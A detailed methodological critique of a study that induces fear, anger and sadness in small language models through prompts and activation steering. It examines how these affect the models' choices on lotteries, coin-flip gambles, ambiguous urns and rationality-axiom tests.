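Other work makes this baseline credible. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge et al., 2026) found that models fall into two groups when they make risky choices. Reasoning models tended towards rational choices and gave similar answers regardless of which option came first or whether the problem concerned gains or losses. Conversational models were less rational and more sensitive to both the order of the options and the framing as gains or losses.

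A steep baseline makes any shift easy to see, but it makes slopes harder to compare. If a model never makes a mistake on either side of zero, the logistic fit has no best slope, because a steeper curve always fits slightly better. A few wrong answers then make the fitted slope finite. "Half the original slope" would mean little with such a baseline, and comparing error rates at each EV gap would be more informative.

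### Fear and anger by prompt and by vector

The two methods moved Qwen3-4B's choices in the same directions but by very different amounts.

| Condition | Gambling | Response to the EV gap |
|---|---|---|
| No emotion | Starts near an EV gap of zero | Sharp |
| Fear prompt | Almost none at any gap tested | None visible |
| Anger prompt | More, including gambles worth less than the sure amount | Substantially weaker |
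| Fear vector, strength 35 | Somewhat less | Still rises with the gap |
| Anger vector, strength 35 | Somewhat more | Still rises with the gap |

These differences affect the quality of the decisions. On this set of lotteries, a model that always picks the better option gains an average of $2.25 a question over one that always takes the sure amount. A model that accepts every gamble or flips a coin gains nothing on average, because the good and bad gambles are equally common and equally large. A saturated model, which always refuses or always accepts, therefore loses as much here as one that chooses at random. A cautious model that gambles only when the gamble is worth at least 10% more than the sure amount would keep about three quarters of the gain.

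Tak and colleagues describe the effect of the vectors as closer to human behaviour. They treat the direction of the effect in Lerner and Keltner's work as settled, although the human evidence for lotteries is weak. A small shift in the model is certainly more human-like than a total refusal to gamble, but if momentary fear barely changes people's lottery choices, the most human-like steered curve would hardly move.

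The fear and anger vectors had the same length and were added to the same two layers, yet one reduced gambling and the other increased it. The size of the disturbance cannot explain this difference, so the vectors' direction must have mattered.

### Stronger and weaker emotions

Even when the prompt called for only mild fear, Qwen3-4B almost never gambled at any EV gap in the tested range. An experimenter using prompts therefore can't produce behaviour between the ordinary level of gambling and a near-total refusal to gamble, at least with the wordings that Tak and colleagues tried.

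With the vectors, by contrast, the curve at first moved gradually in the expected direction as strength increased. At large strengths, Qwen3-4B's choices also became less responsive to the EV gap, so the curve flattened as well as shifted. This order is consistent with how steering works, which is by adding a scaled vector to the model's activations.

The useful range seems narrow. The main setting of 35 is near the top of the range Tak and colleagues recommend for this model, and they elsewhere call 40 relatively large. They do not give the strength at which the slope begins to fall, so an experimenter who uses their settings could be close to that point without knowing it, and would have to check the curve again for each new model.

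Steering only some of the tokens may have preserved Qwen3-4B's sensitivity to EV. The formula in the appendix on steering adds the vector at every token, but according to a later appendix, the main experiments steered only the newly generated tokens, which are the model's reasoning and answer. If so, Qwen3-4B read the lottery without steering and could still draw on unaltered representations of "40%" and "$138" while writing fearful sentences. Adding the vector while the model reads the question might flatten the curve at lower steering strengths, so the result may not carry over to experiments that steer every token.

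### How much EV sensitivity the vectors preserve

According to the paper, activation steering "largely" preserves "monotonic dependence" on the EV gap, meaning that the probability of gambling never falls as the gamble gets better. This is a weaker property than an unchanged slope, since even the invented chooser with a slope of 0.1 had a monotonic curve. A fitted logistic curve rises everywhere or falls everywhere whatever the data look like, so its smooth shape is not evidence that the choices themselves were monotonic.

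Tak and colleagues show the choice curves in figures but don't report the fitted slopes or intercepts, or their confidence intervals. Estimating the slopes by eye is unreliable here. A logistic curve with slope t rises from 10% to 90% over about 4.4/t dollars, which is $4.40 when t = 1 and $8.80 when t = 0.5. Both curves would fit within the range of −$15 to +$15 and look clearly S-shaped, although the second chooser is only half as sensitive to value.

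Tak and colleagues report effect sizes with 95% confidence intervals, using Hedges' g, a difference in averages divided by the spread of the data. For the lottery task, the average is the overall rate of gambling, which can stay the same when the slope collapses, so this measure cannot detect the collapse. They also warn that a larger effect need not be more human-like if it comes from saturation.

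Pooling the four stakes on one dollar scale can also make the vectors look worse than they are. Suppose steering makes a model gamble only when the EV is at least 10% above the sure amount. It would accept a gamble with an EV gap of $5 when the sure amount is $50, but refuse one with the same gap when the sure amount is $100, because the margin is then only 5%. The plotted probability at that gap would be 50%, and the fitted curve would rise gently even though the model follows an exact rule. Some of the apparent loss of slope at high strengths could therefore come from a growing percentage margin. Fitting separate curves for each stake, or plotting against δ instead of dollars, would show how much.

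Unreadable answers could push the estimate the other way. The gambling rate is an average over recorded choices, and a strongly steered model may fail to give one. Dropping those trials would leave only the ones where the model was still coherent, making the curve look steeper than the model's overall behaviour justifies. Tak and colleagues do not report how many answers they could not read as a choice.

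They also report no random-vector control. This matters less for the shift in how often the model gambles, since the contrast between fear and anger already shows that direction affects it, than for the slope. If a random vector of length 45 flattened the curve as much as a fear vector of that length, the lost sensitivity would have nothing to do with fear. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) includes such a comparison. It steers models toward risk-taking instead of an emotion, compares nine ways of making the vector with random directions, and adjusts for the model and the layers steered.

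These results support the modest claim that, at a strength of 35, Qwen3-4B still gambled more as the gambles improved and did not saturate as it did under the fear prompt. It is unknown how much of its original sensitivity it kept. Most of the missing numbers would be easy to compute from the raw choices. The ICLR 2026 conference site lists the work of Tak and colleagues. The paper links to a code repository, and according to an appendix, the full code and processed data will be released upon acceptance.

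### Lost slope or a higher threshold

The flat line under the fear prompt could mean either that the model stopped responding to expected value (EV) or that it would have gambled only for a higher EV than any gamble offered. Tak and colleagues write that emotion prompts substantially weaken EV sensitivity. That is a reasonable reading for the anger prompt, under which the model gambled on some questions and not on others. The data can't support it for the fear prompt, because no gamble's EV was more than about 15% above the sure amount.

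A textbook example shows how narrow that range is. In it, a person values money by its square root, so each extra dollar matters less than the one before. Offered $50 or a 40% chance of $138, this person compares 7.07 with 0.4 × 11.75 = 4.70 and takes the $50. Even at 70%, the most favourable odds in the experiment, the gamble would have to pay 43% more on average than the sure amount before they took it, so they would refuse all 320 lotteries. They still respond to value, and would take a 40% chance of $350 over the $50.

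Other answers from the same models give mixed evidence on this question. When offered coin-flip gambles that could lose money, the models almost always refused under the medium-intensity fear prompt. Where weaker wordings left enough variation to fit a curve, the fit mainly showed that the models needed a larger gain before accepting any loss, which looks like a raised threshold.

An answer about saving lives looks more like a rule against uncertainty. Qwen3-4B had to choose between saving one person for sure and an action with a 25% chance of saving five people and a 75% chance of saving three. Under the fear prompt, it chose to save one person, although the uncertain action would save at least three. No degree of risk aversion explains this choice, since even someone who cares only about the worst case should prefer three lives to one. This is a single printed example, and without the unsteered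 model's answer to the same question, it cannot prove that fear was the cause. Still, if the prompted model applied the same rule to money, it would have chosen the sure sum over the gamble however large the prize.

Tak and colleagues ran another test, with a range wide enough to help, to check whether models' preferences were consistent. They offered models $20 for sure or a lottery between $30 and $10, and raised the probability of the $30 from 0% to 100% in steps of five points. At 100% the lottery is a certain $30, so a model that still responds to value should switch to it at some point, while a model that only avoids anything labelled as a gamble might never switch. They also ran their consistency tests on the emotional variants and found modest declines in consistency that grew with the strength of the emotion, for prompts as well as vectors. But the scores for different strengths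 are averages over anger, joy, sadness and fear, and they combine this test with three others, so the result for fear alone could be much worse than the average.

The prompt in this test also told the model to maximise its monetary gain, whereas the main lottery task left the goal open. Even if the model switched cleanly between the sure sum and the gamble at some probability, that would show only that a model given the fear prompt can choose by expected value when told to. A decisive experiment would keep the main task's wording and the fear prompt, and raise the prizes until the gambles were worth two, five or ten times the sure amount.

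### Differences between models

Qwen3-8B, one of the models that reason before answering, behaved similarly. Under the fear prompt, it gambled so rarely in some settings that Tak and colleagues could not fit a stable utility curve. The two Qwen models share a developer and much of their training, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models would be.

The reasoning version of Olmo-3-7B fits the general claim less well. When Tak and colleagues estimated how quickly extra money lost its value under fear, prompting sometimes separated the fear condition from the neutral one more clearly than the steering vector did. This reverses the order found in Qwen3-4B, though on a related measure rather than the choice curve itself. They conclude that the effects of steering depend on the model family, and in their abstract they describe activation steering as less reliable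 than prompting.

Llama 3.1 provides only limited evidence about how emotions affect choices under risk. It has no thinking mode, and models that answered without one often gambled at nearly the same rate whatever the EV gap, even before they were steered. Steering such a model toward an emotion can still shift its rate of gambling in the expected direction, but the model has little sensitivity to the EV gap for the emotion to preserve or remove. The shift is therefore weak evidence that fear or anger changed a judgement about risk, since the vector may only have made one of the answers more likely.

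The contrast between saturated prompts and graded vectors therefore rests mainly on Qwen3-4B. The larger Qwen3 model supports it, and Olmo is a partial exception. All of these are small open models, and the lottery results don't show where a much larger model's curve would shift or flatten.

### Reasoning about fear or playing a part

Tak and colleagues attribute the extreme answers to the prompted model keeping a calm, deliberative style and treating fear as a premise for concluding that it should avoid the gamble. They compare this with the "theory-theory" in psychology, which holds that people understand other minds by applying a folk theory about how feelings lead to actions. They compare activation steering with the alternative "simulation" account, in which a person enters something like the other's state and sees what they would do. A folk theory may include only the rule that fear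 makes people avoid risk, with no estimate of how much, and a model that applies this rule literally would refuse every gamble.

A simpler explanation is that the model is following the prompt's instruction to pretend to be frightened. The answer format allows it only to repeat one of two options, so it can show fear only by refusing the gamble. Human experiments have a similar problem when participants guess what the experimenter expects and act accordingly.

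The two explanations overlap, because a model that obeys the instruction still needs some idea of what frightened people do, but they predict different responses to milder wording. A model with a sensible theory of fear should predict that a slightly nervous person would accept a gamble worth 15% more than the sure amount, at least sometimes, whereas a model that is role-playing fear should refuse it even when the wording is mild. The failure of mild wording therefore slightly favours role-play, although a crude enough theory of fear would produce the same result.

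A question with no risk gave similar evidence. Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether it preferred $20 or $30. It said it was indifferent when prompted to be angry, but chose $30 when steered with an anger vector at a strength of 80. Few people believe that anger makes anyone indifferent to ten dollars, so the first answer makes more sense as a way of acting angry than as the result of a folk theory of anger. This is again one example, and the unsteered model also wavered over whether an AI can prefer money before it chose $30.

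If role-play is the main cause, the prompted curves do not measure the effect of an incidental emotion. Nobody in the human studies asked participants to let a film clip influence their choices, but the emotion prompt makes the feeling part of the task. Tak and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts make the source of the emotion explicit, and propose less obvious inductions. One version would have the model read a frightening story, with no instruction to feel or act in any way, and then offer it the same lotteries. If the model still took good gambles, its near-total refusal under the fear prompt would look like compliance with the instruction. If it refused them all again, the role-play explanation would be much weaker.

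## Odds, losses and unknown chances under the same steering

A choice curve shows how often a model gambles, but different kinds of caution can produce the same curve. A model may refuse a good gamble because extra money matters less to it as the amount grows, because it treats a 40% chance like a 30% chance, or because it dislikes gambles whatever they pay. Tak and colleagues tried to separate these causes by fitting the parameters of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people's risky choices depart from expected value. They also gave the models gambles that could lose money and gambles with unknown odds. Most of the fitted values come from Qwen3-4B in thinking mode.

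### Utility and probability weights

The fuller model replaces the EV gap with a difference in subjective value,

w(p) × u(G) − u(S)

where G is the prize, p its probability and S the sure amount. The function u converts dollars into utility, and w converts the stated probability into the weight it carries in the decision. If both functions leave their inputs unchanged, the difference is simply the EV gap.

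Tak and colleagues define the utility of an amount x as u(x) = x^r. When the exponent r is 1, every dollar adds the same utility. When r is below 1, each extra dollar adds less than the one before, so with r = 0.8, doubling a prize raises its utility by only 74%. The chooser in the earlier example who valued money by its square root has r = 0.5. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) gives about 0.88 as the standard estimate of r from people's choices.

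For probabilities they use a function devised by the economist Drazen Prelec:

w(p) = exp(−B(−ln p)^A)

*Theory as data compression* (2026), which compares models of choice under risk, calls the two parameters elevation (here B) and curvature (A). When both are 1, w(p) equals p. Raising B lowers the weight of every chance, which makes the chooser more pessimistic. When A is below 1, the chooser gives small chances too much weight and large ones too little, as people usually do. When A is above 1, the chooser does the opposite. The table gives three invented examples.

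| A | B | Weight of a 30% chance | Weight of a 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30% | 70% |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 22% | 71% |
| 0.8 | 3 | 3% | 27% |

With no emotion added, Qwen3-4B's exponent was about 1 and its weighting close to a straight line. The fear vector lowered r smoothly as steering strength rose, from about 0.95 to about 0.8. It also raised both A and B, and the model gave too little weight to small and moderate chances while staying near its baseline for large ones, as in the middle row of the table. (The caption of the chart showing these weights at different strengths names Olmo-3-7B, whereas the text around it is about Qwen3-4B, so it is unclear which model they belong to.)

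Fear prompts produced a much more extreme weighting curve, in which even high probabilities received little weight. Milder wording reduced the curvature somewhat, but B stayed large and A stayed below 1, as in the bottom row. The exponent was also more extreme under prompting and varied unpredictably with the wording.

Qwen3-4B's fitted curve under the fear prompt lies far below the diagonal, but this mostly reflects the formula and the fitting procedure, because the model refused almost every gamble. Suppose a model values money linearly and refuses every gamble worth up to 15% more than the sure amount. It must then give a 70% chance a weight below about 61%, since 0.70 / 1.15 = 0.61. A weight of 60% and a weight of 6% predict these refusals equally well.

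### The margin that curved utility requires

The exponent has a direct meaning for the lotteries. With undistorted odds, a chooser is indifferent when p × G^r = S^r. Rearranging this gives the ratio of the gamble's expected value to the sure amount at that point:

pG / S = p^(1 − 1/r)

For r = 0.8 the power is 1 − 1.25 = −0.25. At p = 0.30 the ratio is 0.30^(−0.25) = 1.35, so the gamble's expected value must be about 35% higher than the sure amount. If the sure amount is $50, the prize has to be $225, compared with $167 for a risk-neutral chooser. At p = 0.70 the ratio is 1.09, and a prize of $78 is enough.

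| Chance of winning | Margin needed, r = 0.95 | Margin needed, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.5% | 35% |
| 35% | 5.7% | 30% |
| 40% | 4.9% | 26% |
| 45% | 4.3% | 22% |
| 55% | 3.2% | 16% |
| 60% | 2.7% | 14% |
| 65% | 2.3% | 11% |
| 70% | 1.9% | 9% |

None of the gambles in the lottery task had an expected value more than about 15% above the sure amount. A chooser with an exponent of r = 0.8 who never made a mistake would therefore refuse every gamble with a 55% or lower chance of winning. Such a chooser would accept 24 of the 160 favourable lotteries, all at the three highest probabilities. With r = 0.95, the same chooser would accept 152. Lowering the exponent by 0.15 is therefore enough to produce most of the change from ordinary behaviour to refusing every gamble.

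Tak and colleagues describe no other set of gain lotteries, so the fitted exponents presumably come from these questions. If so, the evidence for a value of 0.8 comes almost entirely from gambles with a 60% to 70% chance of winning. At 30%, the model's refusals show only that a 15% margin was not enough. The 35% figure comes from the formula. A model that accepted a 20% margin, or one that refused a 30% chance at any margin, would have given the same answers.

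The exponent is also hard to reconcile with the choice curve. At a strength of 35, the fear vector reduced Qwen3-4B's gambling only moderately, whereas a chooser with r = 0.8 who made no errors would take just 7.5% of all the lotteries. The value of 0.8 may apply only to the strongest steering, or inconsistent answers may have affected the fit. Reporting the exponent at each strength, with a confidence interval and the raw choices, would settle this.

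The required margin is a percentage that doesn't depend on the stake. With a 30% chance, r = 0.8 means an extra $3.51 at the $10 stake and an extra $35.12 at the $100 stake. The fitted exponents are therefore consistent with the earlier suggestion that a growing percentage margin causes some of the flattening at high strengths, but they don't prove it.

### Curvature, pessimism or plain reluctance

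Utility and probability weights are harder to tell apart than two separate charts suggest. Put the Prelec function into the condition for indifference, and the sure amount that is worth as much as the gamble comes out as

S = G × exp(−(B/r)(−ln p)^A)

The points of indifference depend on r and B only through the ratio B/r. A chooser with r = 0.8 and B = 1 is therefore indifferent at the same points as one with r = 1 and B = 1.25, for every prize and probability. Lotteries that pay either one prize or nothing cannot separate the two by their points of indifference, however many are used. In principle, the pattern of errors around those points could help, because the exponent changes how utility differences grow with the stake, but a model that hardly ever makes errors provides little of this information.

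Other parameters do have distinct effects. The table shows how many dollars more than the sure amount a gamble must be worth when one parameter changes and the others stay neutral.

| Change | $10 stake, 30% chance | $10 stake, 70% chance | $100 stake, 30% chance | $100 stake, 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.8 | $3.51 | $0.93 | $35.12 | $9.33 |
| B = 1.25 | $3.51 | $0.93 | $35.12 | $9.33 |
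| A = 1.3 | $0.71 | −$0.91 | $7.14 | −$9.05 |
| Intercept (t = 1, b = −3) | $3.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 |

An intercept is a fixed dollar charge for gambling, so it would make a model avoid small gambles far more than large ones. A higher A makes the chooser too cautious at long odds and too eager at short ones. The lottery task used four stakes and eight probabilities, so it could have distinguished these patterns, provided the model switched from refusing to accepting somewhere within the 15% range.

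Tak and colleagues fixed r at 1 and left the probabilities undistorted when they drew the choice curves. They don't say what they held fixed when they estimated the weighting function and the exponent. If they estimated each with the other held neutral, the fall in r and the rise in B under the fear vector may be one change reported twice. The data support the claim that fear raised the margin Qwen3-4B needed before it would gamble, but they don't show whether the model cared less about large prizes or discounted its chances of winning them. Lotteries whose worse outcome also pays something, such as one that pays either $30 or $10, would help separate the two explanations, because the exponent then affects both outcomes.

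### Coin flips that can lose money

Prospect theory also holds that a loss weighs more than an equal gain, by a factor called the loss-aversion ratio, λ. Estimating λ requires gambles that mix gains with losses. *Theory as data compression* leaves λ out of its models because each of its lotteries involves only gains or only losses. Ge et al. had a related problem with loss-only gambles, where λ and the decisiveness of the model's choices affect behaviour only through their product.

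Tak and colleagues therefore offered coin flips with a 50% chance of winning G and a 50% chance of losing L. Each amount took every whole-dollar value from $5 to $14, which makes 100 pairs. Rejecting the gamble paid $0 for certain. The experimenters varied the wording and shuffled the order of the options, as in the lottery task. They then fitted

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(k + mG + nL)))

and found the line along which the model accepts half the time:

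G = −k/m + λL, with λ = −n/m

If λ is 1 and k is 0, the model accepts whenever the gain exceeds the loss. If λ is 1.5, it takes a possible gain of $12 to offset a possible loss of $8.

Qwen3-4B had a λ of about 1 when unsteered, so it showed little sign of loss aversion. As the fear vector grew stronger, λ rose to about 1.5. Tak and colleagues compare this with an experiment by Schulreich, Gerhardt and Heekeren (2016) in which fear cues also made people more loss-averse.

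Marks and Vollberg gave nine unsteered chat models choices between sure amounts and 50:50 gambles, with sums from £0.20 to £12. Their estimates of λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with a classic human estimate of 2.25 and a recent meta-analytic one of 1.96. Even when steered strongly toward fear, Qwen3-4B is therefore still less loss-averse than the average person, and other models have a similar λ without steering. This comparison is rough because the tasks and fitting methods differ.

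The same experiment is a reason for caution in inferring a model's choices from its reports about feelings. When Marks and Vollberg asked how a single gain or loss would feel, eight of the nine models rated gains more intensely than equal losses. This asymmetry largely disappeared in the models' choices. In the two models studied most closely, the models' own ratings did not reliably predict choices better than the amounts of money did.

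### A steeper line or an entry fee

*Sparks of Rationality* gives two accounts of how the fear vector affects coin flips. According to the main text, the vector adds a positive intercept, which Tak and colleagues call an "entry fee", an extra gain that the model requires before it accepts any loss. According to the appendix on steering strength, the vector raises the slope λ. Elsewhere, the paper allows for either effect or both. Only the slope measures loss aversion. An entry fee makes the model reluctant to gamble, but beyond that fee, each extra dollar of possible loss still needs only one extra dollar of possible gain to offset it.

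The grid of gambles makes loss aversion hard to distinguish from an entry fee. A chooser with λ = 1.5 and no entry fee would clearly disagree with one who has λ = 1 and an entry fee of $3.50 on only three of the 100 gambles: winning $8 against losing $5, $13 against $9, and $14 against $10. On two more, the loss-averse chooser would be exactly indifferent. A few gambles with larger stakes would have shown which description fits, since with a possible loss of $50, the loss-averse chooser would require a gain of $75 and the other only $53.50.

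Psychologists have the same difficulty with people. *Why do people reject mixed gambles?* (Zhao, Walasek and Bhatia) proposes that high rejection rates can come from a predecisional mechanism instead of a higher weight on losses. This idea is worth taking seriously for steered models because, in the simplified account given earlier, the vector adds the same amount to the log-odds of accepting every gamble. That would produce a fixed bias against accepting and leave λ unchanged. A rise in λ would be more interesting, since it would mean that the vector had changed how the model weighs losses against gains.

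Curved utility can also raise the fitted ratio. Tak and colleagues assume utility is close to linear for such small sums. If gains and losses both followed the exponent of 0.8 fitted to the lotteries, the indifference line would have a slope of λ^(1/0.8), and a slope of 1.5 would correspond to a true λ of 1.38.

Under the medium-intensity fear prompt, the model rejected nearly every coin flip, so λ could not be estimated. The largest ratio of gain to loss on offer was 14/5 = 2.8, so any λ above 2.8 predicts universal rejection, as does an entry fee above $9. Even with a fairly ordinary human λ of 2.25, the model would accept only four of the 100 gambles. To draw a line for this condition, Tak and colleagues set its slope to 1.05 times the largest ratio among the rejected gambles. If the model rejected everything, that slope is 2.94 regardless of how loss-averse the model is. They describe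 the line as a proxy, and it is not an estimate of loss aversion.

Milder fear prompts left enough variation in the choices for a fit, and they mainly added a large entry fee. Not all other models behaved like Qwen3-4B. In the reasoning version of Olmo-3-7B, the fear prompt mostly raised the entry fee, while the vector changed both the fee and the slope in a different mixture. Several models that answered without reasoning had coefficients with the wrong sign, meaning that a larger possible loss made them more likely to accept. Their λ cannot be interpreted sensibly because they had not followed the structure of the gamble to begin with.

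### An urn with unknown contents

The odds were known in all these tasks. Tak and colleagues also tested ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones. Each question offered two urns of 50 balls. One held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held an unspecified mixture of the two colours. Drawing a red ball paid the same prize from either urn, for example $30. Since there is no reason to think either colour is more common in the second urn, both urns give an even chance of winning and have the same expected value.

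Many people prefer the urn with known odds. Most unsteered models chose it almost every time, far more consistently than people typically do. The version of Olmo-3-7B without reasoning largely followed the order in which the options appeared, which made it look neutral.

This task used sadness because Baillon, Koellinger and Treffers (2016) had found that it makes people more neutral about ambiguity. A sadness prompt made Qwen3-4B choose the known urn slightly more often, contrary to the human result, while a sadness vector made it choose the known urn less often, as in people, with the largest change at high prizes. Strengthening the vector brought the model closer to neutrality, but with different wordings of the prompt it still chose the known urn almost every time. The vector had a similar effect on the reasoning version of Olmo-3-7B, but results for Qwen3-8B were erratic.

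Reduced ambiguity aversion and simple disruption of the model would look alike in this result. A model that already picks the known urn nearly every time can hardly move except toward 50%, and a model that ignores the question and answers at random would also pick the known urn half the time. The effect depended on the size of the prize, which suggests that the steered model was still reading the question, but a random-vector control would be stronger evidence. Another useful test would make the unknown urn pay a few dollars more. A model that is neutral about ambiguity should then switch to it almost every time, while one that answers at random should stay near 50%.

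### Prices and delayed payments

Two further tasks measured buying and selling prices and preferences about the timing of payments. Unsteered Qwen3-4B would sell household items for an average of $5.17 but pay $7.89 to buy them, whereas people usually ask more for something they own than they would pay for it. Its choices between earlier and later payments implied that it would accept less compensation for longer waits. Because these baselines are so far from human behaviour, a shift under an emotion is weak evidence of whether the emotion works as it does in people.

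### Why a larger effect can be less human

To compare the tasks, Tak and colleagues converted each emotion's effect into Hedges' g, the change in the average divided by the pooled standard deviation. A positive value means a shift in the direction reported for people. They then combined the values with a random-effects model, which estimates an average while allowing the true effect to differ between tasks. This average covers moral judgements, legal blame and sharing money as well as risk.

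Their verbal summary is that, for Qwen3-4B, prompting was more strongly aligned with human behaviour overall than the vectors were. Some individual effects were close to zero under both methods, such as the effects of anger and sadness on stereotyped judgements. Others were the opposite of those seen in people. For instance, the anger vector increased recommended welfare payments, although angry people reduce them.

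The overall ranking does not necessarily contradict the conclusion that vectors produce more human-like behaviour, because g measures the size of a shift rather than its similarity to the human one. It grows as behaviour moves further in the expected direction, even when the shift overshoots the human one. Saturation also raises g, because a model that always gives the same answer has no variation, which shrinks the standard deviation in the denominator.

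For the lottery task, the table compares a risk-neutral chooser, who takes half of the 320 lotteries, with choosers who make no errors and differ only in their exponent, and with one who refuses every lottery.

| Chooser | Favourable lotteries accepted (of 160) | Overall rate of gambling | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.95 | 152 | 47.5% | 0.05 |
| r = 0.92 | 124 | 38.8% | 0.23 |
| r = 0.8 | 24 | 7.5% | 1.06 |
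| Refuses every gamble | 0 | 0% | 1.41 |

Wake and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.22 between fear and caution, across choices and estimates of risk, which corresponds to a standardised difference of about 0.45. On this scale, the chooser with r = 0.92 shows about half the average human effect. The one who refuses every gamble shows about three times as much, yet gets the highest score for human alignment.

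Even this comparison is generous, because the two standard deviations measure different things. In a human experiment, the spread comes mostly from differences between people. Here it comes from differences between questions, since the model always gives the same answer to the same question. If the experimenters had added many lotteries worth twice the sure amount, g would have changed without any change in the model. A better measure would be the difference, in percentage points of gambling, between the model's shift and the human shift on the same questions, which would penalize overshooting and undershooting equally.

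## What written-out reasoning does to a steered choice

Nearly all the results for Qwen3-4B so far come from thinking mode. Written reasoning might weaken an added emotion's effect on a choice, because the model can work out what each option is worth. It might also strengthen that effect, because every sentence a steered model writes becomes part of what it reads next. Tak and colleagues claim that reasoning makes models more rational and more sensitive to emotional steering. They tested the claim about rationality with both lotteries and questions about consistency.

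### Four axioms and their test questions

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's version of expected-utility theory starts from four axioms for consistent preferences. Anyone who follows them chooses as if they had assigned a utility to each outcome and picked the option with the highest average utility. A person can follow these axioms and still dislike risk. For example, the earlier chooser who valued money by its square root obeys all four but refuses every gamble in the lottery task.

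| Axiom | Requirement | Test question | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two options can be compared | $100 today or $105 tomorrow, asked in both orders | The answer changes with the order, or the model declines to compare |
| Transitivity | If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C | Three options in pairs: a lie that saves a life, a silence that costs it, a truth that costs it | The answers form a circle |
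| Continuity | Some mixture of the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one | $20 for sure, or a lottery between $30 and $10 whose odds improve in steps | The model switches back and forth |
| Independence | Mixing the same third outcome into both options leaves the preference unchanged | A 67% chance of $30 or a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases | The preference reverses |

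A model's score is the share of questions, triples or comparisons on which it complies. The scores need a baseline because random answers often comply too. A model that flipped a coin between the two options would pass half the completeness questions, half the independence comparisons and three quarters of the transitivity triples, since only two of the eight possible sets of answers to a triple are circular. A model that always answered "A" would fail every completeness question but pass the triple in the table as Tak and colleagues print it, with the lie ranked first and the truth last.

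The printed independence question is also easy, because the first option pays at least as much as the second whatever happens and the prompt includes an instruction to maximise monetary gain. People usually break the independence axiom when one option is certain. Many prefer $3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of $4,000, yet prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Each option in the second pair is a 25% chance of getting the matching option in the first pair, and otherwise nothing. A person or model that overvalued certainty out of fear could make these inconsistent choices and still answer the printed question correctly.

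In every family tested, models that reasoned before answering complied more often than models that did not. Tak and colleagues report the scores only in charts, but they considered the difference large enough to justify estimating utilities for reasoning models alone. Ge et al. found a similar divide in risky choices, and their paired comparisons of open models suggest that training for mathematical reasoning is a key factor. Qwen3 helps show whether the training or the written reasoning accounts for the difference, because the same weights run with thinking on or off.

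Emotional steering lowered compliance modestly, and more so at higher strengths. The vectors ranged in strength from 25 to 45, and the prompts from "very low" to "very high" emotion. Tak and colleagues describe two views of emotion in people, one that it makes choices less consistent and the other that it changes what a person wants while choices remain consistent. They take the decline as support for the first view. But a small decline doesn't mean that a model still responds to expected value. A model that refused every gamble could give the same answer in both orders and never show circular preferences, so it could score well on completeness and transitivity even with a choice curve that was flat at zero.

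### Lotteries with thinking turned off

The choice curves show the benefit of reasoning more directly. With thinking on, unsteered Qwen3-4B switched sharply between options near the point where their expected values were equal. The curves for models that answered without reasoning were often nearly flat before any steering.

The arithmetic probably explains much of this. To choose between $50 and a 40% chance of $138, a model has to compare $50 with 0.4 × $138, which is about $55. In thinking mode, it can write out the multiplication and its result before answering. Without thinking, it has to begin by repeating one of the options, so its first word or two commit it to a choice.

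If the choice curve is flat, the model's choices don't vary with expected value (EV), so there is no EV sensitivity for steering to preserve. Steering toward fear may still lower the curve and steering toward anger may raise it, as expected, without making the choices any better or worse.

This comparison is limited in two ways. The gambles were never worth more than about 15% above or below the sure amount, so a model that fails on them might still choose a 40% chance of $500 over $50. Reasoning also did not help in the same way on every task. In choices between earlier and later payments, Qwen3-8B required a larger premium for a longer wait even with thinking off, while Qwen3-4B showed the opposite pattern with thinking on.

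### What the models wrote before answering

The published reasoning suggests that prompts and vectors affect choices in different ways. In the question described earlier, under the fear prompt, Qwen3-4B correctly calculated that the uncertain option would save an average of 3.5 lives, against 1 for the certain option. It wrote that the uncertain option was probably the correct answer, then chose the certain one because the instructions told it to pretend to be afraid.

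When steered with an anger vector at a strength of 80, Qwen3-8B wrote irritably while choosing between $20 and $30. It wrote that the question might be a trap and that the user might take it for a child who couldn't handle money. But it also repeatedly noted that $30 is more than $20, and it chose the $30. This is what Tak and colleagues mean when they contrast "emotional thinking" with "thinking about emotion".

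The fear vector at a strength of 100 did more damage in the choice between $105 tomorrow and $100 today, which Qwen3-8B misread as asking which option was worse. Near the start, the model wrote that it was shaking and wrote a question about what would happen if the money didn't arrive tomorrow. A frightened person might well have that worry, and it bears on the choice, but the model did not develop it. Later, while copying out the permitted answers, it wrote the first three letters of "Indifferent" and then "frightened", the kind of error to expect from too strong a vector.

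The steered model's final answer was the $100 today. With the fear prompt, the model had given the same answer after more orderly reasoning, because money today is immediate and certain. If the steered model was still answering the question it had misread, it had picked $100 today as the worse option, so it preferred the other one. A table of results would still count both answers as a preference for safety.

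The bad trace came from steering at strength 100, the top of the range Tak and colleagues recommend for this model after balancing text quality against the strength of the emotion. It therefore matters for the claim that vectors produce "human-like" shifts. One trace from a different model and task does not show that confusion caused the main lottery results for Qwen3-4B, but occasional confusion could produce a curve that looks human.

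Suppose a steered model loses track of one question in five and then takes the sure sum, but otherwise chooses the option with the higher expected value (EV). It would accept 80% of the good gambles and none of the bad ones. If half the gambles were good, its overall rate of gambling would fall from 50% to 40%. It would still gamble more when the gamble was better, so the results would resemble mild risk aversion with intact EV sensitivity. But a cautious model would mostly refuse gambles with a small advantage, whereas the confused model would refuse 20% of the good gambles however good they were. The logistic curve can't represent this 80% ceiling because it always approaches 100%. Checking the refusals at the largest EV gaps, and reading the reasoning behind them, would distinguish confusion from caution.

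Even without steering, a model's written reasoning does not always match its answer. In its unsteered choice between $20 and $30, Qwen3-8B ended its reasoning by concluding that it should answer "Indifferent", but then chose the $30.

### Steering the reasoning and leaving the answer alone

Tak and colleagues also tried steering Qwen3-4B only while it reasoned, turning the vector off for the answer. They used a strength of 40 and compared choice curves, utility, probability weights and loss aversion. Some details changed, but the effect on choices was broadly the same.

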